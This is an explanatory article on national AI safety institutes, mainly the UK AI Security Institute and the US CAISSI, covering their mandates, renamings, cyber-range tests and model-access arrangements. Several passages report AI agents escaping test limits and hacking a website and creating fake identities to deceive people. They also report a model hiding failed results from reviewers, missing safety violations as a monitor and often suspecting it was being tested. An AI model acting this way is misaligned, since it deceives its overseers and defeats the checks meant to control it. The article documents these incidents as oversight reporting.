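# National AI safety institutes and emergency response to AI incidents

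## What is a national AI safety institute?

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Most have no power to regulate, so they can tell ministers what a model can do and tell its developer where the safeguards are weak, but they usually cannot block a release. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since autumn 2026, US federal agencies have used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, whether or not it exceeds human ability. Bodies of this type are still usually called AI safety institutes.

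National AI safety institutes mainly test AI systems. The American centre has also begun writing guidance on AI incidents, which are roughly events in which an AI system causes serious harm.

### What the institutes test

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at the time, so the boundary moves with each major release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now AISI, acknowledges that people dispute the term. It also puts narrow, single-purpose systems in scope if their potential for harm is high.

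An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. A model may have an ability that its safeguards stop the public from using. The founding paper listed four areas for early evaluations: help for malicious actors, for example with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or self-replication. Ministers ruled out having the institute designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

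In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before it reaches customers. This gives the developer a chance to fix a weakness before anyone can exploit it. Testing before release is also important when the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

A government would want to know whether a model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The AI Security Institute tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that experts build so that an attacker has to get through a chain of steps from the first point of access. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. A harder range followed, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted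 way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the harder range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

In that test, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of what the models can do against a hardened but unwatched network. Finding out how far a criminal would get with the public version requires a separate test of the safeguards.

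### Why governments wanted their own testers

The best-known argument came from Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Sunak said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. Because they had an incentive to build the best models fastest and did not always understand what their models could become capable of, he argued, the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand. The policy was to build expertise inside the state first and hold off on regulation.

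According to the founding paper, developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the examiner has to know which steps are hard.

Only some of these arguments support a state institute. The conflict of interest is a reason to have an independent examiner, but that could be a private auditor or a non-profit. Secrecy is a much better reason for the examiner to be the government, and so is the need for officials to learn the technology themselves, which they can't fully do by buying reports from others.

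The homework argument also has a weakness, because companies still decide whether to submit their models for testing. Sunak's November 2023 testing deal with companies was voluntary, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, although he expected that "binding requirements" would probably follow. Three years later, no binding requirements had followed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

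### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Ministers made it permanent on 2 November 2023, at the end of the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed the United States, Singapore and the developer Google DeepMind among the partners.

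The United States announced its own institute during the same summit, in the week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed the institute within NIST, the federal measurement and standards agency. The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for safety, security and testing, provide test environments for researchers, and work on ways of authenticating AI-generated content. Japan launched its institute in February 2024.

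At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It committed them to little beyond a "shared ambition" to form a network, with steps that "may include" sharing information about models and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The network met in San Francisco that November with ten members. Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul, were not members. The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described their bodies as "technical organisations" and chose four priorities that did not include incidents: research, testing, guidance and inclusion.

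### The first institutes as of October 2024

The standard description of these institutes comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published the month before that meeting. The paper grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with three shared characteristics. They were governmental, which gave them authority, public money and some bargaining power with companies that feared stricter measures later. They were technical, with researchers at the centre. They had a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments. None had regulatory powers, which Araujo and colleagues considered an advantage because it kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights.

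The account gives the institutes three functions:

- Research meant mainly practical work on how to test models and make them safer.
- Standards work meant turning what the researchers learned into guidelines and protocols for others to follow.
- Cooperation covered agreements with companies and other governments, the summits, and an international scientific report on AI risks.

The institutes used evaluations in all of this work. A test that researchers devise can become a standard procedure, and governments that use the same procedure can compare results.

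The "first wave" model largely described one well-funded institute, in Britain, and two others with related plans. Araujo and colleagues acknowledged that only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. It had dozens of researchers and about £100 million, while the American institute had roughly a dozen staff and $10 million. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on tests from abroad.

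Araujo and colleagues also recorded objections. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had argued that developers can game benchmarks, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a welfare office. Other critics feared that institutes would slow innovation or thought they duplicated existing standards bodies. The most awkward objection was that an institute that needs companies' consent to do its work may go easy on them, and that its existence may reduce demand for real regulation. Araujo and colleagues answered that institutes should be transparent and leave enforcement to other agencies. They granted that a single agency with both expertise and legal power might write better rules.

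### The renamings

Within eight months both founding governments had changed the institutes' names. On 14 February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and gained a new team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the work "won't change", but the institute's stated scope narrowed. According to the same release, it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, whereas the 2023 paper had put biased outputs among its evaluation priorities.

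The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess rival countries' AI systems, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, read this as a turn from long-term risk mitigation towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The statement supports that reading of the centre's purpose, but its methods changed much less. The centre stayed in NIST and kept testing models under voluntary agreements. The further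 renaming in October 2026 changed little besides vocabulary, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists almost the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The 2024 account still fits the two institutes' methods, but later events have undermined its confident claim that a purely technical body stays clear of politics. Both countries have changed government since 2023, and each new administration rewrote its institute's mission by announcement.

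### How an institute differs from its neighbours

A regulator enforces binding rules and can punish those who break them. The British founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator", and the American centre works through voluntary agreements. An institute can still do a regulator's technical work by supplying the tests and evidence for a decision. The European Union combined both jobs in its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and also has a safety unit and a seat in the international network.

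Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publish agreed rules for how to do or measure something. They are slow because they need consensus among many parties. An institute can move faster because it can publish a method without anyone else's agreement, but for the same reason nobody has to adopt it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI does not want to mandate requirements and offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards. The American centre is closer to the standards bodies because its host has written technical standards for generations.

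An institute's staff may do the same experiments as a university laboratory, and may fund some of them. But academics choose their own questions, and they rarely get confidential access to a model before release, let alone classified knowledge about weapons. An institute sometimes has both, and in return it works on questions that officials need answered.

A computer emergency response team takes reports of cyberattacks and software flaws, warns those at risk and helps victims limit the damage, whereas an AI safety institute mostly works before anything has gone wrong. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre, a separate organisation, is the national technical authority for cyber security, including that of AI. Institutes have nonetheless taken some steps towards incident response. The founding paper expressed the hope that evaluations would act as an "early warning system" and proposed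 a process for the public to report harms. In late 2026 NIST announced CAISSI's key practices for incident readiness and response in the training and evaluation of AI systems, though these are advice rather than an on-call emergency service.

### What a founder has to decide

A government that wants its own AI safety institute has to decide which body will host it, what its legal basis will be, how to fund and staff it, what access to models it will have, what it will publish, and what role it will play in emergencies.

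The department or agency that hosts an institute influences how it works and whom it works with. Britain first placed its AI Security Institute in the science ministry and has since moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The United States put its institute in a standards agency, and Japan chose an agency that promotes information technology. An institute's legal basis determines how easily a later government can change it. The British and American governments set up their institutes without a dedicated statute, which was fast but also allowed both to be changed quickly in 2025. The EU's AI Office has the backing of a law, the AI Act.

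An institute's ability to hire depends on its budget, because people who can test a frontier model can earn far more by building one. Britain promised to continue its taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, subject to proof of need, and it recruited well despite paying less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Staff seconded from companies bring scarce skills, but they may expect to return to a firm whose models the institute is testing.

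Voluntary arrangements are weakest on access. An institute needs the model early, and some tests require a version with the safeguards off. If the model is unreleased, only the developer can supply that version. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Access resumed after 17 days. The obstacle was another government's request, which matters to anyone founding an institute elsewhere. A domestic law compelling access would help against a reluctant company, but it might not settle a dispute like this one.

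Publishing an institute's results lets outsiders check its work and makes it harder for officials to hide bad news, but full details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker or expose a company's trade secrets. The British institute's founding paper committed it only to sharing findings "appropriately".

The early documents cover emergencies in the least detail. Britain's paper offered other parts of government technical help to "understand and respond to AI systems", but did not specify who would call on the institute in a crisis or what it could demand of a company. A government setting up an institute can confine it to advice, make it the place where developers report incidents, or give it a part in containment, which means stopping an AI system from acting further and limiting the damage already under way. Each step beyond advice needs more legal authority than the last, as well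 as staff on call.

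## How does the UK AI Security Institute work?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers for access to their models, usually before release. It tries to get the models to do dangerous things under controlled conditions, then reports the results to the developers and to ministers, and publishes some of them. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the institute as the model for the later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

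### Staff, money and leadership

The AI Security Institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On its home page, the institute now reports having over 100 technical staff, including former senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and describes a "unique structure" that lets it operate "like a startup" within government.

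On its home page, the institute offers recruits "substantial funding and computing resources" and priority access to the best models, but gives no amounts. The government has promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level, which gives some idea of the scale. The institute pays less than AI companies do.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors. Its best-known technical leader, Jade Leung, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI while running the institute's technical work. The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

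### The move to the centre of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI. AISI moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but official notices in September still carried the Cabinet Office's name, and the footer of AISI's website still named the abolished department at the end of November.

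The move changed who listens to the institute but gave it no new legal powers. Its minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet, and when its directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November, he read two passages of their letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute's closeness to the Prime Minister gets it a quick hearing, but also leaves it with less distance from the government when a finding is unwelcome.

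### How a test begins

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has to ask developers for permission to test their closed models, and they may refuse. By February 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, and it has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. On its cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

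Testers next decide which version of the model to use. They measure ability with the safeguards off, because a refusal would hide it, and need the protected version only to test the safeguards themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI supplied a pre-release version with the cyber safeguards off for the test of GPT-6.2 Astra described below, and that AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model about a week later. A typical run took more than 15 hours and there were 12 of them, so the testers must have had several going at once to finish in four days.

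The institute builds its tests with Inspect, an open-source toolkit it wrote. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts: a set of problems, a procedure by which the model works on each one, and a scorer that grades the outcome. In a hacking task, the model issues a command, the software runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. This loop repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of budget. Companies, universities and other governments can run the same software, so a new institute does not have to write its own. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released more of its evaluation code, along with an "Engineering Playbook".

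The AI Security Institute also tests models on subjects other than hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. The institute also gave models three kinds of autonomy task: skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous by itself, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication, in which the model tries to copy itself onto other computers.

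### From single puzzles to whole networks

The institute has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. It began by asking chatbots questions, then moved to "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

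Such a challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones", the small company network that Mythos Preview completed in April 2026, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview completed the test, which involves taking over a network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and scores were still rising when the models reached that limit. An institute's computing budget therefore affects what it finds. A poorer institute that ran the same test with a lower limit could have concluded that no model could take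 over the network.

The AI Security Institute cautioned that nobody was defending the range and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test did not show whether it could attack the industrial part. A later version of Claude Mythos soon solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

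### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the hardened range that the two OpenAI models compromised, with the security firm SpecterOps, which also sells ready-made ranges to other customers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, which followed many of the practices that defenders recommend. Constantin gives the figures from the December report:

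| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw new behaviour from the models, which formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools where existing ones fell short. De Zoete wrote on X that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

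The safeguards were switched off, there were no defenders, and the test setup contained an error, so these figures are a limited guide to what would happen at a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls the extra access from the error a head start. Correcting the error and rerunning the test would show how much that access helped.

The lack of defenders is the bigger gap. In April, AISI said its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response, because undefended networks would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. The Zero Energy range was much harder to break into, but it still had nobody responding to attacks. As AISI predicted, two models now succeed every time and differ only in speed and price, so it already needs another range.

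The safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one with roughly the ability of GPT-6.2 Astra could be free to download by the middle of 2027, and whoever downloads it can remove its safeguards. This estimate extrapolates from a gap that AISI measured on weaker models, but it is still a good reason to test with safeguards off. The NCSC has already urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

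For this kind of test, an institute has to pay more for expert labour than for model usage. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000 of model usage, but the work also took five months from people who know how to build and secure a corporate network.

### What happens to the results

Testers who find a flaw in a safeguard have to tell the developer first, because publishing it immediately would show attackers how to exploit it. In February 2026, for example, The Economist reported that AISI had found several serious vulnerabilities in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and that the developer had fixed them before launch. A voluntary system works well in such cases because the company wants to know about the flaws, the institute has testers who understand the weapons, and both want the flaws fixed before anyone else finds them.

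A dangerous ability is a different kind of finding, because the only remedy may be to hold the model back. AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, a threshold in the company's safety rules. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI published its report, a blog post with a longer technical paper, about two weeks later. Ministers and OpenAI may well have known AISI's results earlier, but anyone else who wanted a second opinion on the rating had to wait until the model was on sale.

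### Testing by consent

AISI can neither compel access to a model nor block its release. If a developer refuses access, AISI can only complain to ministers or wait for the public version, which will have its safeguards on. A developer may also refuse at someone else's request, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked for new models to be withheld from AISI.

Consent also affects how much outsiders learn. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament, told Burnham at a committee hearing in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcript). Byrne did not name the evaluator, but any tester who relies on a company's goodwill faces the same problem, because pushing hard for publication may mean less access later.

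The arrangement came under more pressure after incidents involving AI agents that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The same month, an agent in one of AISI's cyber tests created fake human identities to deceive people outside the test. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts this among three major escapes. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied, how confident ministers were in the companies' testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

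In October, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but saw it "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

AISI has been better at showing the state what frontier models can do than its founders could reasonably have expected, and the Zero Energy report is the kind of independent warning they wanted. But the institute was never equipped to restrain an unwilling company. Some critics want Parliament to put it into law so that its access to models no longer depends on companies' goodwill. The usual worry is that developers would share less with a body that could use the information against them, which is reasonable but applies mostly to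 extras such as unreleased prototypes and frank conversations with engineers. A legal right to test finished models before release would give the institute a minimum level of access that no company could withdraw.

### The argument over the 2025 change of name

In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

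Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, warned that a country could make itself less secure by putting frontier models into its defence systems. Khlaaf argued that the models have security flaws and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead it to declare the systems safe too early. Khlaaf said the evaluations had to be independent and insulated from partnerships with industry.

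Others worried that "security" would cover only the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, addressed this in a letter to Parliament. Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore them.

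The institute's work since then mostly supports Kyle's account. Research on loss of control has continued, as has some research on society, although ministers had said that AISI would no longer focus on bias or free speech. In December 2025 *Science* published an AISI study of political persuasion, which found that extra training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate. In June 2026 the institute released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The institute took on more work on crime and defence but dropped its focus on bias, so the OECD's description of the renaming as a broadening of the mandate is half true.

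Khlaaf's point about independence has held up better. AISI hires from the companies it tests, signs research agreements with them and needs their permission to do its most important work. This doesn't prove that AISI has been lenient, and the Zero Energy report is not good publicity for a product. But the report confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already given itself. A finding that a developer disputes would be a harder test of independence. The cyber ranges don't settle the question about defence either, because they measure how well a model attacks a network, and an army would also want to know how easily someone could attack the model.

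### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors gave Burnham a much broader warning. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this process will go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They concluded that if development continues as it is, AI may improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it, though they called this "highly uncertain" too.

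The press made the letter sound slightly firmer than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the institute. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this himself between two quotations from the letter.

The directors were more definite about the present, writing that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

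Faisal also gives figures to support the claim about speed. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it pays its researchers, excluding shares. Both figures come from the companies, which decide for themselves what counts as AI "leading" a piece of work, and AISI has no right to go in and check. Even if the definition were generous, Anthropic's increase over six months would be remarkable.

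The institute's own results on GPT-6.2 Astra may be more troubling. According to Faisal, AISI found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases. Surprisingly, it missed them in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. These misses matter because developers increasingly rely on one model to check another's work.

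The model suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs. This is a minor problem for a test like Zero Energy, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the exercise. It is more serious when the test measures how a model tends to behave, because good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. AISI's methods are therefore strongest for assessing what models can do and weakest for assessing the loss of control that its directors were warning about.

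Burnham responded on 30 November with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to secure during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. They are human control, transparency (including rapid reporting of incidents), independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He also offered other countries the institute's expertise and set up a Cabinet committee on AI that he chairs. Independent verification would change AISI's work the most. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, where they could watch a model during development instead of receiving it a week before launch. Unless Parliament legislates, they too would need the companies' permission to be there.

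## How does the US centre at NIST work?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests AI models for the US government, mostly with the consent of their developers. It is small and has had no permanent director since July 2026. Like its British counterpart, it cannot block a model's release. Much bigger agencies also work in this area. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, has been responsible for deciding which models qualify for federal review before release.

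### Three names

Under President Biden, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had a broad remit, from dangerous capabilities to the labelling of AI-generated content. In February 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its director, and the institute gained a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organisations.

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. The centre's priorities did change, as it became industry's main point of contact in government for testing and took on a role in competing with China. According to NIST, it looks for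 backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign models and works towards "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave the centre the more political job of studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publishing the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes that instruction in a letter to Lutnick. A March 2026 slide presentation by NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for the centre, none of which includes the word "safety": the spread of AI through the US economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

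The third name, in October 2026, brought no new mission.

### Why federal bodies write "super intelligence"

The president prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Federal agencies have adopted the term. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, although the AI Risk Management Framework listed on it has kept its name.

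Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the government's usage more aspirational than accurate.

### Money and people

Congress allocated $10 million to the institute in March 2024. The Biden administration asked for more, but appropriators responded with cuts. The centre still gets $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That sum would employ only a few dozen specialists, even if none of it went on computing. The centre had roughly a dozen staff in 2024 and has lost people since.

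It has also lost two directors in one year. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, four days after he started. Khanna reports that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. The Associated Press reports that Fall resigned. Khanna also calls it a resignation in one passage but, citing press reports, describes it as a removal by the White House in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the centre's acting director since then.

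### What it means to have no statute

Congress created NIST by law, and the Senate must confirm its director. CAISI has neither protection, because it exists by decision of the Commerce Department. This let the Biden administration open an institute within days of announcing its AI policy, and may also have helped the institute outlast that policy. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the institute continued as a unit of NIST.

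The drawback is that a commerce secretary can quickly change the centre's name, mission or director. No law sets a term for the director, requires the centre to publish anything or entitles it to see a model. Congress can attach conditions to the centre's funding, but otherwise members have had to write letters. In a letter dated 13 August 2026, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the removal of two directors and the disappearance of documents about testing agreements. Some members would rather pass a bill to establish the centre in law.

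The Associated Press calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department". It has no independence in the legal sense.

### Agreements with developers

The centre first gained access to closed models through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which NIST would receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing test results and left out the other leading developers.

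In spring 2026 the centre filled most of the second gap through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The centre had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. In May, however, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, as Transformer reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal didn't itself cancel the agreements, but it made checking what the companies had promised harder for outsiders.

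The centre's reports give a better idea of how useful such access is. For an assessment in July 2026, its testers used non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off.

### The June 2026 framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a second route to unreleased models, which works roughly as follows:

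1. The government develops a classified set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and sets a threshold.
2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules on secrecy and intellectual property.
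4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the government sees a model up to 30 days before the developer releases it to the other trusted partners. News reports tend to say 30 days before public release, but if the partners then had the model for a month, the government could see it two months before the public did. The order sets no minimum. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

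CAISI hardly features in the framework. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, lead the work. NIST's director appears only as the person through whom the commerce secretary is to give advice, which BGR notes was a late addition to the draft. The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the framework, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's older agreements to see it early.

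The Congressional Research Service lists other ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. It also warns that federal systems holding confidential details about frontier models would be an attractive target for hackers. The order provided no new funding.

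### How voluntary is it?

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section, and the government keeps any powers it has under other laws. Ten days after the order, it used one of those powers to apply export controls to two Anthropic models, which effectively took them off the market for several weeks.

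Other developers cooperated that summer. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. This claim goes a little beyond the evidence, since a licensing system would normally have published criteria and an appeals process. Still, a company would probably hesitate to decline an invitation after seeing a competitor lose two products.

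### What the administration has declined to release

The White House said it had finished the framework on 1 August. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials do not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

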